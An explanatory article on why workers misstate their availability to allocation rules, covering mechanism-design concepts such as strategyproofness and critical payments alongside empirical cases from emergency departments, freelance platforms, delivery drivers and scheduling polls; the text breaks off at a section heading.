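# Strategic availability declarations by workers in algorithmic allocation, and whether honest reporting can be made to pay

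## What workers declare and why misreporting can pay

An allocation algorithm is a fixed rule, run by software or by hand, that uses workers' reports and other data to assign shifts, trips, cases or tasks. Retail chains use such rules to fill rotas, ride-hailing companies to send out drivers, and social work agencies to hand out cases. Only the workers know much of what the rule needs, such as when they are free, how much work they want and which jobs they would turn down. So the allocator (whoever runs the rule) asks them. A worker's answer is called an availability declaration, and the worker can often do better by giving an untrue one. The subject belongs mostly to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who hold private information and act in their own interest.

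Software that directs workers is now common. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers and found that 90% of firms in the United States, 79% on average in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. For tools that instruct workers, including those that allocate schedules and activities or assign clients, the shares are 90%, 69% and 25%. These figures are a generous measure of how many firms allocate work using what staff declare, since a firm counts if it has a single tool, and a scheduling program can run without asking staff anything.

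### Three kinds of report

An allocator may first ask workers for a time window. New employees at IKEA's stores in the United States record the days and times when they are consistently free, and managers build the schedule from that (Schneider and Harknett 2024, *IKEA Self-Scheduling Intervention*). Research on errand and delivery platforms starts from the same kind of data. *DATA-WA* (2025), a method for assigning tasks at physical locations, uses each worker's availability window and aims to assign as many tasks as possible. In *Online Mechanisms* (Parkes 2007), a textbook chapter on rules for making decisions while people come and go, people can lie about their windows. They report an arrival time, a departure time, and the value of being served in between, all of which are private information.

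Workers may also declare an amount of work. IKEA employees have an "hours level", a range of weekly hours, and their actual hours within that range depend on a manager's labour budget. In the model in *Task Assignment on Spatial Crowdsourcing* (2016), each worker has a limit on how many tasks they hold at one time.

That maximum is also a threshold, a declared limit beyond which the worker refuses. The same model has another, a square around the worker's location outside which they accept no work. Uber (2025) lets drivers set the lowest passenger rating they will accept and turn the limit on and off, so a driver can, for instance, apply it only at night. Workers do not declare every threshold to the allocator. In *Operations in the on-demand economy*, Gurvich, Lariviere and Moreno-Garcia model workers who each draw a new private threshold every period and log on only if the pay on offer exceeds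 it.

*Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility* (Zang and Andrade, 2025) studies owners who rent out their idle computers. Each owner reports both a minimum price per period and the number of periods the machine is free. A freelancer's declaration has much the same form, though it covers a person's time rather than a machine's.

### Which way the lie goes

Workers over-declare when they report more availability than they have, and under-declare when they report less. Which one benefits them depends first on whether they want the work.

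Many people in hourly retail jobs want more work. *Improving Work Schedules in Hourly Jobs* (Lambert, 2009) cites American survey data from 2001 in which 34% of people working 15 to 29 hours a week wanted more hours and 6% wanted fewer. Lambert also surveyed front-line managers at a national women's clothing chain. Of these managers, 94% agreed that they try to hire sales staff with maximum availability, and 79% agreed that they give more hours to staff with greater availability. However, 89% disagreed that they give more hours to people who seem to really need the money. The managers all worked for one chain and were describing their own habits, but their answers show a clear incentive to overstate availability. An applicant with a class on Tuesday evenings has a reason to leave it off the form and deal with any scheduling conflict later.

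Similarly, Schneider and Harknett report that IKEA's newer scheduling software automatically approves any increase in declared availability but requires a manager's consent for a cut. This is reasonable for a store that needs cover, but it also means that workers can easily overstate their availability and may then have difficulty correcting it.

When people would rather avoid the work, they can have a reason to hide what they are able to do. Highsmith (2026), in *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design*, studies foster care in the United States, where agencies want a balanced allocation, meaning that caseworkers have equal numbers of cases or equal workloads. Many agencies use rotation, which gives the next case to the caseworker who has waited longest since their last one. Rotation doesn't rely on reports from caseworkers, so they have nothing to misreport, but it also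 doesn't account for differences between them, such as who does well with teenagers or lives near the family. Some supervisors instead match cases to skills such as fluent Spanish. In a survey that Highsmith draws on, the caseworkers who received these cases, typically experienced ones, came across as "overwhelmed" by one difficult case after another. A caseworker who sees this happen to a colleague has a reason not to mention that they speak Spanish. *Popular information* (2007), a lay summary of that year's Nobel prize in economics, mentions a more direct form of misreporting, in which well-insured workers claim to be sick to reduce their workload.

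When workers declare a minimum rate of pay, they can gain by under-declaring their availability even for work they want. A reservation wage is the lowest pay at which a worker would accept a given job. Suppose a worker with a reservation wage of 15 an hour declares 16, and the declared figure helps to set the pay. The worker loses the jobs that would have paid between 15 and 16, which were barely worth having, but earns a little more on many of the others. *Popular information* makes the same argument about the sale of a piano at a price halfway between the buyer's and seller's declared figures. The seller overstates the piano's worth to raise the price, while the buyer understates it to lower the price. If both valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then even in the best equilibrium they trade only when the piano is worth at least 0.25 more to the buyer than to the seller, so some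 sales that would benefit both don't happen.

Workers who ask for more may get less work, as Uber's experience in California suggests. For about a year, Uber let drivers there set their own multiplier on the fare. Uber's *Upcoming changes to the driver app* (2021) announced the end of the feature and reported that 80% of riders matched with a driver whose multiplier was above 1 had declined the fare and not asked again, and that drivers with high multipliers had received fewer requests. Uber published these figures to defend its decision, and they don't separate small mark-ups from large ones. They still fit the theory that a higher threshold brings better terms but less work, so the most profitable figure to declare need not be far above the true one.

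Over-declaring availability is also easier to detect than hiding it. A worker who over-declares will eventually be assigned a shift they cannot work, but the rule never assigns a free evening that a worker has hidden.

### A Friday and a Saturday shift

Many rotas mix popular and unpopular work, so a worker can refuse the unpopular work as a way of getting the popular work. For example, three workers are all free on Friday and Saturday. Each day has one shift to fill, and no worker gets both. To each worker, the unpopular Friday shift is worth 2 (the pay, say, less the nuisance), the popular Saturday shift is worth 10, and getting no shift is worth 0. The rule fills Friday first, at random among those who declared themselves free that day, and then fills Saturday at random from the rest.

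If all three are honest, each has an equal chance of getting Friday, Saturday or nothing, which is worth (2 + 10 + 0) / 3 = 4 on average.

Now suppose one of them falsely claims to be busy on Friday. One of the other two gets the Friday shift, and the liar and the remaining worker have equal chances of getting Saturday's. The liar's expected value rises from 4 to 5, half of Saturday's 10. Each honest worker now has a half chance of Friday and a quarter chance of Saturday, worth 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, down from 4.

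Perhaps the lie only works while the others stay honest? The table gives a worker's average result for every case.

| How many of the other two hide Friday | Result if the worker declares Friday | Result if the worker hides Friday |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 |
| One | 3.5 | 5 |
| Both | 2 | 3.33 |

In the last row, an honest worker is the only candidate for Friday and is certain to get it, which is worth 2, while a third hider joins a three-way draw for Saturday. Hiding gives the better result in every row, so a worker who cares only about their own result should hide Friday whatever the others do. If all three do this, each can expect 10 / 3, or 3.33, which is less than the 4 they could expect if everyone were honest, and nobody works on Friday. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best move leaves all of them worse off.

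The incentive to hide Friday comes from the order in which the rule fills the shifts. If the rule fills Saturday first and then Friday from the workers left over, honest reporting again gives 4, but hiding Friday gives only 3.33, because Friday now goes to someone who has already lost the Saturday draw and has no reason to turn it down. This order works because all three workers prefer Saturday. A colleague who preferred Friday would gain by hiding Saturday, so choosing the right order requires information about workers' preferences that an allocator doesn't have.

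The problem can also arise without a disliked shift or a badly ordered rule. Dughmi and Ghosh (2010), in *Truthful Assignment without Money*, consider people who divide a set of tasks, where only each person knows which times and places are feasible for them. In their smallest example, one person can do either of two tasks, worth slightly more than 1 and exactly 1 to them. A second person can do only the better task, also worth 1 to them. A rule that maximises total value gives the better task to the second person and the other task to the first, for a total of 2. If the first person claims to be unable to do the other task, the rule gives them the better one, because they value it slightly more than the second person does. The first person gains almost nothing by lying, but the total falls from 2 to little more than 1.

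### When honesty is a best choice

A mechanism is an allocation rule together with any payments, treated as a game in which the workers' moves are their reports. The idea goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a system in which people send messages and a preset rule assigns an outcome to each possible set of messages. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is a best choice for each worker, at least when the others are honest. The Friday-first rule fails even this weak requirement, because a worker whose two colleagues report honestly gets 5 by misreporting and 4 by telling the truth.

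A strategyproof rule is incentive-compatible in the strong sense that honest reporting is best whatever the others report. Hurwicz's original use of "incentive-compatible", in 1972, had this strong meaning, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007). Under such a rule, workers don't need to guess what their colleagues will report. Under the weaker kind, as Parkes defines it, honesty is best only on average, and only for a worker who correctly judges what the others are likely to want and expects them to be honest too. However, Highsmith proves that no mechanism for handing out cases can be at once strategyproof, balanced in the long run, and efficient in the sense that no reshuffle of the cases would help one caseworker without hurting another.

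Neither property guarantees that a group of workers can't gain by misreporting together. A mechanism is group strategyproof if no set of workers can all gain this way. Workers who share a break room or a group chat are well placed to coordinate their reports.

By the revelation principle, if a mechanism produces an outcome when all workers make their best moves, another mechanism can produce the same outcome by asking workers directly for the truth and making the truth a best answer. An allocator looking for the best mechanism therefore needs to consider only those that make honest reporting a best answer, and if none of those achieves a goal, no mechanism does.

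The proof of the revelation principle builds the workers' misreporting into the rule. Under Friday-first, all three workers hide that they are available on Friday, so that shift stays empty and Saturday goes to one of them by lot. A rule that ignores declarations about Friday, leaves the shift empty and draws lots for Saturday produces the same result, and gives nobody a reason to lie. The principle shows only that an honest rule can match the result of a manipulated one, and here that result is poor because the Friday shift goes unfilled.

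The revelation principle can fail for time windows, as Parkes shows with one buyer and one item worth 1 to them. The buyer stays for either one day or two, and the seller wants to sell only to a two-day buyer. The seller charges 3 on the first day and refunds 2.01 on the second if the buyer is still there, so the net price is 0.99. A one-day buyer would miss the refund and so doesn't buy. If the seller instead just asks how long the buyer is staying and charges 0.99 to anyone who answers "two days", a one-day buyer can give that answer and gain 0.01. The refund prevents this because a buyer who has left cannot claim it. Parkes's remedy is a "heartbeat", a bare message that the person must send in every period of the window they declared. For a shift worker, clocking in would serve this purpose.

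An allocator can respond to misreporting in four ways. It can pay for honesty, for example with a critical payment, which is the highest price a worker could have asked and still been hired, regardless of what they did ask. It can use rules that need no money, such as the uniform rule, which gives everyone what they ask for up to a common cap when hours are short. It can check declarations and penalise false ones, or it can stop asking and let workers choose. For all four, there is still dispute over whether the allocator will use what it learns against workers and whether workers behave as the theory assumes.

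## How workers misstate their availability in practice

False declarations are hard for researchers to count and for allocators to spot because usually only the worker knows the truth. A wrong declaration may also be an honest mistake, or it may have been true when a new employee filled in the form and since gone out of date. The more convincing studies therefore look for something that changes what a worker gains from a false report without changing their real availability. If the reports change too, strategy is the likely explanation.

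### Doctors who keep patients too long

The best evidence of under-declaring comes from a hospital, where doctors in effect declare their availability through the number of patients they appear to be treating. *Teamwork and Moral Hazard among Emergency Department Physicians* (Chan 2014) studied 380,699 visits over six years to one large academic emergency department with two treatment areas, called pods, each with up to two doctors. Under one system, a triage nurse assigned each new patient to a particular doctor. The nurse could see on a computer how many patients each doctor had, but not how much work those patients still needed. A doctor who didn't want another patient could therefore delay discharging one who was ready to leave, which Chan calls foot-dragging. Under the other system, the nurse assigned patients to a pod, and the two doctors there decided between themselves who would take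 each one.

One pod always let the doctors divide up the patients themselves. The other switched to that system in March 2010, which the administrators considered a minor change. Most of the doctors worked under both systems, and their pay, a salary with a 10% productivity bonus, stayed the same. Chan compared the two pods before and after the switch and found that stays were 11 to 15% shorter, or about 20 to 25 minutes per patient, when doctors divided up the patients. He found no detectable change in hospital admissions, return visits, costs or deaths, though the estimate for deaths was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference.

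Shorter stays could have other causes, such as doctors picking the patients who suit their skills. So Chan looked at patients who had arrived at the hospital but hadn't yet gone to either pod. These patients add nothing to a doctor's current work but make it more likely that a discharge will bring a new patient. When the nurse assigned patients, each extra arrival in the previous hour lengthened stays by 0.6%. When the doctors divided up the patients, extra arrivals had no effect. This response accounted for essentially all of the difference between the two systems, and doctors didn't order more tests or treatment during the extra time.

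Chan also tested what happens when colleagues can see the true workload. Doctors in the same pod can notice whether a colleague looks busy, or whether staff keep going into a patient's room. Even when the nurse assigned all the patients, a doctor with no colleague in the pod responded about five times as strongly to new arrivals as a doctor with one. A doctor alone in the whole department didn't stall at all, because there was nobody else to take the next patient. Most of these comparisons follow the same doctor through a single shift, as colleagues come and go, so error or changed plans are unlikely to explain the pattern. The evidence comes from one hospital, though, and can't separate the effect of colleagues' better information from the embarrassment of being seen to stall.

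The nurse could try to allow for foot-dragging, and Chan's model shows how much this helps. Suppose two doctors have one patient each. The first doctor's patient needs one hour of care, and the second doctor's patient needs two. A new patient will arrive at a random moment in the second hour. A delay of *d* hours reduces the first doctor's utility by *d*², and taking the new patient reduces it by 4.

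If the nurse always chooses a doctor with no patients over one who still has a patient, the less busy doctor's best delay is the full hour. Both doctors then look equally busy, and the nurse can do no better than choose at random. If she chooses the doctor with no patients only three times in four, the best delay falls to half an hour, and the less busy doctor gets the new patient 62.5% of the time. However, she has to stick to this rule even when she can see that one doctor is free and she would rather send the patient there.

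Foot-dragging persisted for a few months after the pod switched systems, as workers adjusted. In May 2011 the department moved both pods to assignment by the nurse, found that this reduced efficiency, and changed back in January 2012.

Doctors sometimes avoid patients openly as well. In *The Efficiency of Slacking Off*, Chan found that emergency doctors accept fewer patients near the end of a shift. Doctors who do take late patients spend less time on them and run up higher costs, and Chan concludes that the amount of slacking off is close to the best achievable. A doctor who seems unwilling to take patients at the end of a shift may therefore have a good reason.

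### Open availability in shops

Shop workers have the opposite incentive, since many want more hours. Managers told Lambert in a survey that they favour staff with greater availability. According to Lambert's slides, this matters because retailers keep many people on the payroll so that managers can add or remove short shifts as demand changes. Each extra employee leaves fewer hours for the others, and employers rarely guarantee a minimum. In the University of Chicago Crown School's *Time to Reschedule*, Lambert adds that without guaranteed hours, a worker who limits their availability at all might not get scheduled.

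Lambert's survey of managers didn't compare what staff declared with when they were actually free, so it can't show how many of them overstate.

Interviews suggest that the reason a worker gives can matter as much as the hours. Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, interviewed three nurses at a retirement home. All three initially favoured treating everyone equally, but considered who had the greater need when discussing particular conflicts. One thought a doctor's appointment should count for more than a trip to the hairdresser. Another was upset that colleagues took her availability for granted because she was young and had no family obligations. If planners work this way, a worker can gain by exaggerating the reason for a request, and a worker with no children has the most to gain from inventing an obligation.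 However, the interviews were about fairness, and three are too few to show how often workers do this.

### Freelancers with thirty hours to spare

Over-declaring is easier to study on an online labour market, because the platform records what workers declare and how they respond to offers. Horton (2018), in *Buyer Uncertainty about Seller Capacity*, studied a platform where employers post jobs, such as programming or data entry, and can invite freelancers to apply. Employers couldn't see how busy a freelancer was. The busiest freelancers received the most invitations but accepted fewer than 10% of them, while the least busy accepted more than 30%. When freelancers gave a reason for refusing, 48% chose "Too busy on other projects".

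The platform first tried to infer who was available by giving more weight in its search results to freelancers who had recently applied for jobs, since they were presumably looking for work. Horton mentions reports that some people then applied for jobs they didn't want, just to appear higher in the results, but gives no figure for how many did.

The platform then let freelancers state on their profiles, for free, that they had more than 30 hours a week available, had less than 30, or were open to offers as needed. At first this worked well. Horton compared the same freelancers at different times and found that when they declared more capacity, they received more invitations, accepted a larger share of them, quoted lower rates and were more likely to get the job.

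The declarations then lost most of their value. *Costly Capacity Signaling Increases Matching Efficiency* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45% of freelancers claimed more than 30 hours when the feature was new, and 88.6% did in the months before the paper's 2021 experiment. By then, freelancers who claimed more than 30 hours accepted 37.9% of invitations, and those who said "as needed" accepted 37.8%. Only the small group who declared less than 30 hours differed much, accepting 25.2%.

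Invitations give freelancers a reason to overstate their availability, since they are useful even to those with no time for more work. Freelancers normally pay a small fee to apply for a job, but not when they are invited, and a job offer can help them negotiate with another client.

Some of the drift was probably neglect. The share of freelancers who changed their declared availability in a given month fell from about 4.5% to 0.6%. Someone who joins with free time can truthfully claim 30 hours, then take on more work and never update the profile. They would then be overstating their availability without planning to deceive anyone, although a freelancer whose old claim keeps bringing in invitations has little reason to correct it. The mix of freelancers on the platform may also have changed. The figures clearly show that the declarations became uninformative, but not what share of freelancers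 misreported on purpose.

In the experiment, 243,126 freelancers could rent an "available now" badge for about 30 cents a week, but only a randomly chosen half of the employers could see it. Freelancers who rented the badge already had more contracts than the others, yet they were much more likely to apply when invited. Employers who could see the badges formed 2.63% more contracts. Freelancers evidently knew things about their capacity that the free declaration no longer conveyed and that employers couldn't work out from how busy the freelancers looked. Two years after the platform introduced the badge for everyone, freelancers who rented it were still receiving about 50% more invitations.

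A small fee can separate freelancers with spare time from those without it because the badge brings invitations rather than jobs. A freelancer with no spare time would pay for invitations that rarely lead to a contract.

### Phones in trees

A driver's location, which the phone sends automatically, is also a kind of availability declaration. In September 2020, Bloomberg reported that phones were hanging in trees outside Amazon delivery stations and Whole Foods shops in the Chicago area. Amazon Flex drivers, who deliver parcels in their own cars, were apparently using them to get work. According to Engadget's *Amazon drivers are hanging phones in trees to get more deliveries*, the dispatch system alerts the drivers closest to a pickup point, and the jobs disappear quickly. A driver with a phone by the door could therefore get a job ahead of one waiting a block away.

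The Bloomberg story carried by Fortune (2020) describes organised cheating. Drivers believed that an intermediary was using the phones to collect routes and pass them to others for a fee. A person familiar with the scheme said that the organiser probably took $8 of the $18 hourly pay, and that some drivers might not have had the documents they needed for the job.

All of this rests on the accounts of drivers and an unnamed source, and nobody has published a count of the phones or of the routes drivers won with them. According to Oddity Central, an Amazon spokesperson told Business Insider that the story was inaccurate and that the tactic wasn't very effective. However, Inverse's *Amazon wasted no time in squashing delivery drivers' hack* cites a later Bloomberg report that drivers who had used the trick were getting less work, while people further away were getting more offers. If that is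 right, the trick worked until Amazon changed how it sent out jobs.

Where the dispatch rule favours the nearest car, a ride-hailing driver could use software that feeds the app a false position to appear closer to a passenger.

### Polls that everyone can read

Workers may also change their declarations when colleagues can see them. Zou, Meir and Parkes (2015), in *Strategic Voting Behavior in Doodle Polls*, studied polls on Doodle, a website where an organiser proposes meeting times and participants tick the ones they can attend. Participants can see earlier answers in open polls but not in hidden ones. The study covered 345,297 open polls and 7,390 hidden ones that users in the United States created in the summer of 2011. On average, participants ticked 53% of the times in open polls and 39% in hidden ones.

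The extra ticks went mainly to times that nearly everyone had already approved and, more surprisingly, to times that almost nobody had. Among people who answered eleventh and ticked a time that all ten earlier participants had approved, 20% in open polls also ticked times that only one earlier participant had approved, compared with 9% in hidden polls. For times that five of the ten had approved, the rate was lower in open polls, at 51% compared with 66% in hidden ones.

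Zou and colleagues suggest that people want to seem cooperative. *Doodle Poll Games*, by Obraztsova, Polukarov and colleagues, describes the extra ticks as "safe" choices. Ticking a time that has no chance of being chosen looks helpful and carries no risk, but ticking a moderately popular time might help it beat the one the participant prefers.

The sample is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the organisers chose whether their polls were open or hidden and may have used the two kinds for different events. The data also don't include anyone's real availability, so people might be overstating in open polls, understating in hidden ones, or both.

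In theory, a group can also gain by hiding availability in a poll. *Teams in Online Scheduling Polls* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with three teams, each of which wants to make up the largest possible share of the attendees. At 9am the teams have two, one and three members free, and at 10am they have two each. If all report honestly, the times tie at six people each. If the second team claims that nobody is free at 9am, the meeting is set for 10am, and the team makes up a third of the attendees instead of the sixth it would have at 9am. The other two can retaliate by both claiming that nobody is free at 10am, which moves the meeting to 9am and shuts out the second team. The paper doesn't test whether real teams do this.

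### What the rules rewarded

The table sorts the cases by what a worker had to look like in order to gain.

| What the rule rewarded | Who could gain | Possible misreport | Evidence of strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking busy | Emergency doctors | Keeping patients who could leave | Strong, from one hospital |
| Looking free | Freelancers | Claiming more than 30 hours | Good, though some claims were probably just old |
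| Looking free | Shop staff | Leaving limits off the form | An incentive, with no measurement of misreporting |
| Looking eager | Freelancers | Applying for unwanted jobs | Anecdotes |
| Being close | Delivery drivers | Placing a phone near the pickup point | Drivers' accounts, which Amazon disputes |
| Seeming cooperative | Participants in open polls | Ticking times that won't win | Large sample, but true availability unknown |
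| Having a pressing reason | Nurses | Exaggerating the reason | Three interviews, which didn't ask about it |

The nurse assigning patients to doctors and the employers hiring freelancers both looked for someone with time to spare, but only the freelancers wanted to be chosen. In Chan's model, if doctors wanted extra patients, the busier ones would discharge people too early in order to look free.

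Most of these misreports were also easy to make. A freelancer could claim 30 hours and then turn down the work, and a driver needed only a spare phone. Overstating availability may be riskier for shop staff, because they might have to work the shift or miss it, and missing it could hurt them more if the employer keeps a reliability score.

Declarations don't necessarily become more honest when colleagues can see them. Foot-dragging fell in the emergency department, where doctors could see some of each other's actual work. Participants in an open poll can see only each other's answers, and many of the extra ticks were for times that had no chance of winning. A manager who shows the whole team everyone's declared availability might get people to tick more shifts without getting any more people for the shifts that are hard to fill.

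## Paying workers so that an honest time window is their best report

An allocator that sets pay can remove the gain from a false report by promising each worker the best pay they could have got by hiding some of their time or asking a different price. In return, the allocator learns who is free and who would do the job most cheaply.

### Why a separate auction each day fails

When there is only one job to fill, a Vickrey auction is enough. Each worker names a price, and the worker with the lowest price gets the job and is paid the second-lowest price. A worker's own price decides whether they get the job but not how much they earn, so they have no reason to exaggerate their price.

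The auction loses this property when the allocator repeats it every day. Suppose there is one job on Monday and one on Tuesday. Each is worth 30 to the allocator, who won't pay more than that. Each worker wants only one job. A is free both days and has a cost of 10, meaning A would do the job for anything above 10. B is also free both days and has a cost of 12. C is free only on Tuesday and has a cost of 20.

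If all three are honest, A wins on Monday and receives B's ask of 12. On Tuesday, B beats C and receives C's ask of 20. But if A claims to be free only on Tuesday, B takes Monday's job, and A beats C on Tuesday and receives 20 instead of 12.

A could also earn 20 without lying about the window, by asking 15 for either day, because B would then win Monday and A would win Tuesday. Parkes describes the same problem with buyers instead of workers, where customers bid for ice cream that a seller makes one cone at a time. A customer willing to pay up to 100 pays 80 in the first hour, but 60 by waiting until the second hour, when there is less competition.

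### The critical payment

The allocator can keep giving each day's job to the lowest ask among workers who don't yet have a job, and only the pay has to change. Each worker who gets a job receives their critical payment, which is the highest price they could have asked, with the same declared window, and still got a job on one of the days.

If A asks for less than 12, A gets Monday's job. If A asks for between 12 and 20, B gets Monday's job and A gets Tuesday's. If A asks for more than 20, A gets no job, so A's critical payment is 20. B wins Monday's job only by asking for less than 10, but gets Tuesday's job with any ask up to 20, so B's critical payment is also 20. A now earns 20 by reporting honestly and gains nothing by hiding Monday.

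The total is 40, compared with 32 under the daily auctions. But the daily auctions cost 32 only if A reports honestly even though lying would pay A more. If A hides Monday, B is the only candidate that day and can receive the full 30, which brings the total to 50. If A asks for 15 instead, the total is 35. So whether paying for honest reports costs the allocator more depends on how workers would otherwise have misreported.

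The allocator also can't calculate A's pay on Monday evening, because it depends on C's ask, which arrives on Tuesday. Parkes's rule pays workers only at the end of their declared window. On Monday, A knows only that the job will pay at least 12.

### Claiming a free day that doesn't exist

Suppose D replaces A. D also has a cost of 10 but is free only on Monday. If D reports this honestly, D has to beat B on Monday, so the critical payment is 12. If D falsely claims to be free on Tuesday too, D's report is identical to A's, so the rule gives D Monday's job and pays 20. Nobody discovers the lie, because D can do Monday's job and won't also be given Tuesday's.

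| Worker | Declared window | Pay under daily auctions | Pay under critical payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, free both days | Both days (true) | 12 | 20 |
| A, free both days | Tuesday only (false) | 20 | 20 |
| D, free Monday only | Monday only (true) | 12 | 12 |
| D, free Monday only | Both days (false) | 12 | 20 |

Under the daily auctions, D had no reason to lie. Critical payments remove workers' reason to hide a day when they are free, but give them a reason to claim they are free on a later day when they are not.

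Inventing an earlier day doesn't work in the same way. If a worker who is free only on Tuesday claims both days and asks for 10, the rule gives them Monday's job, which they can't do. If they ask for more than 12 to avoid this, they get Tuesday's job for 20, as they would have by being honest. Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and colleagues (2005) note in *Online Auctions with Re-usable Goods* that this kind of rule remains strategyproof even when people can claim to have arrived earlier than they did.

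Most of the theory assumes that D's lie can't happen. Under "no early arrival", nobody can report a start before their true one, for example because they don't yet know about the auction. Under "no late departure", nobody can report an end after their true one. Workers can therefore report less free time than they have, but not more. Hajiaghayi and colleagues consider this reasonable where someone can verify that people are physically present throughout their declared window.

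Parkes's heartbeat messages are one way to verify it. D would have to send a message on Tuesday as well as Monday, and the allocator could refuse to pay the extra 8 if Tuesday's message never came. But if sending the message takes only a tap on a phone, D can do it while working somewhere else. The phones that Amazon Flex drivers reportedly hung in trees suggest that a phone's location isn't good proof of where a worker is. If workers have to come in to send the message, then A, who finished the job on Monday, must make an unpaid trip on Tuesday, which raises A's true cost above 10.

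An allocator can also discourage people from overstating their availability by holding something back until the declared window ends. Porter (2004), in *Mechanism Design for Online Real-Time Scheduling*, studies people who submit computing jobs to a shared processor. They can submit a job late, make it look longer than it is, or give a false value or deadline. Porter's rule returns a finished job only at its declared deadline, so anyone who declares a deadline later than their real one gets the result too late to use it.

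For workers, the allocator would have to hold back pay, and pay is still worth having a day late. *Models for Truthful Online Double Auctions* (Bredin and Parkes, 2005) designs a market between buyers and sellers in which each seller can do one job. It defines a seller's departure as the last period in which the seller is willing to receive payment. This definition fits a nurse poorly, because she can be paid into her bank account after she stops being available to work. Within the model, nobody gains by misreporting their time or price, and the market never pays out more than it has collected. These results also assume that there is a limit to how long anyone stays, and that nobody colludes or bids under more than one name.

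If the allocator can neither verify the window nor hold back anything of value, it can delay the work. Parkes calls a rule "monotonic-late" if it is monotone (defined below) and never gives anyone a job before the earliest departure they could have declared for the same price. D's pay of 20 depends on being free on Tuesday, so D would have to wait until Tuesday, and the lie would fail. But A's and B's pay also depends on being free on Tuesday, so they would have to wait too, and nobody would do Monday's job.

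Parkes proves that this problem is general. If people can freely misreport when they leave, no strategyproof auction without random draws can guarantee any fixed share of the best achievable value. In the proof, many people are willing to wait many days, but the auction can serve only one of them, on the first day, and leaves the remaining days unused.

### Which allocation rules can be made honest

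An allocation rule is monotone if a worker who gets a job would still get one with a lower ask, an earlier start or a later end, if the others' reports stayed the same. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that, when people can't claim to be available at times they aren't, a payment rule can make an allocation rule strategyproof if and only if the allocation rule is monotone.

Their theorem is about buyers competing for a resource such as processor time, but it also applies to workers competing for jobs that are all worth the same to the allocator. If each job is worth 30, a worker who asks for 10 to do one is like a buyer who bids 20 for it.

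Critical payments work with a monotone rule because a worker's pay depends on their window and the others' reports, not on their own ask, and never falls when they widen the window. A worker who asks for too much may lose a job that would have paid more than their cost, and one who asks for too little may get a job that pays less than their cost. Hiding free time can reduce their pay or lose them the job, but it can never raise their pay.

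If the allocator pays nothing to workers it turns away, changing the pay can't make honest reporting the best choice under a rule that isn't monotone. Suppose a rule gives a profitable job to someone who asks 12 for Tuesday only, but turns away someone who asks 10 for Tuesday or another day. The second worker would copy the first worker's report. Parkes has an example where paying 100 to people who are allocated nothing makes honesty the best choice under a non-monotone rule, but few employers would want to do that.

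Monotonicity also rules out some sensible scheduling. Suppose A, who is free on both days at a cost of 10, competes with E, who is free only on Monday at a cost of 11. A good planner would give Monday to E and save A for Tuesday, and the jobs would be worth 19 + 20 = 39 more than they cost. But if a worker with a cost of 5 appears on Tuesday, A gets nothing. A would have done better to claim to be free only on Monday and beat E, so the planner's rule penalizes workers for being flexible.

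The lowest-ask rule gives Monday's job to A. If nobody else appears on Tuesday, Tuesday's job goes undone and the total is only 20. This is close to the worst case, since Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that the rule always achieves at least half of the best possible total. If a perfect schedule would have used a worker whom the rule missed, then on the day that worker would have been used, the rule gave the job to someone at least as cheap. So each worker the rule uses accounts for at most one missed worker besides themselves.

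No strategyproof rule without random draws can guarantee more than half. According to Parkes, a rule that doesn't have to keep people honest can guarantee about 62%. Requiring honesty therefore makes the worst case somewhat worse, but neither figure measures how well the rules do in an ordinary week.

The theory is less reassuring about the employer's wage bill. In the buyers' version, Hajiaghayi and colleagues compare the seller's income with what a standard strategyproof auction would collect if it knew all the bids in advance. The equivalent of the lowest-ask rule can earn arbitrarily far below this benchmark. They also show that, under mild conditions, no strategyproof auction without random draws can guarantee any fixed fraction of it. An auction with random draws does better, but its guarantee weakens as the gap between the highest and lowest bids grows. For an employer, the equivalent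 of income is the value of the jobs minus the wages, so the employer has no guarantee of getting honest reports cheaply.

### Staying within a fixed budget

Many allocators have a fixed budget, so they can't let the total rise from 32 to 40. *OMG* (Zhao, Li and Ma, 2013) presents auctions for this situation. An organiser pays smartphone owners for sensor readings, such as Wi-Fi signal strength along a street, and must decide whom to pay as people come and go.

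In their example, the organiser can spend 16 over eight periods and values every reading equally. The first version of the rule releases the budget in stages. At the end of each stage, it uses the asks received so far to set the price for the next one. One participant has a cost of 2 and is present from period 1 to period 5. They receive 2 if they report their arrival honestly, but 8 if they wait until period 5 to announce themselves.

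Waiting helps because the organiser has released more money by period 5, and the rule has so far received only two higher asks, 4 and 5. The ask of 2 would have lowered the price.

Zhao and colleagues fix the rule with two main changes. The new rule uses a person's ask to set prices only after that person has left, so nobody can influence their own price. It also pays each chosen participant the highest price reached during their declared window. The participant who arrives in period 1 is now promised 2, then 4, then 8 as the price rises, and can't gain by announcing their arrival late.

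The repaired rule never exceeds the budget, but it buys less. In the example, the first version buys three readings for 10 in total, while the repaired version buys two for 16. In Zhao and colleagues' simulation of a Wi-Fi survey of several blocks in Manhattan, a benchmark that received every ask before choosing anyone collected about 1.6 times as much value as the first version and about 2.4 times as much as the repaired one. These figures don't measure exactly how much value is lost by making honest windows the best report, because the simulated participants left immediately under the first version and stayed for up to five minutes under the repaired one.

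### Workers who agree on a price

Critical payments protect the allocator from misreporting by individual workers but not by groups. In the first example, C doesn't get a job, but C's ask of 20 sets the pay of both A and B. If C asks for 29 instead, A and B each receive 29. C loses nothing, and the three can share the extra 18.

Economists have studied similar problems for one-off assignments, where nobody comes or goes. *Elicitation of Honest Preferences for the Assignment of Individuals to Positions* (Leonard, 1983) is an early example. *Eliciting Preferences to Assign Positions and Compensation* studies rules that give each person a job and a sum of money and are strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting. Many such rules exist, but far fewer are also group strategyproof, meaning no group can gain by misreporting together, and those are no more complex than the rules for a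 market where people swap houses without money. If people can bribe each other to misreport, essentially the only rules that still prevent profitable misreporting are those that produce the same result whatever anyone reports.

### Hospital shift auctions

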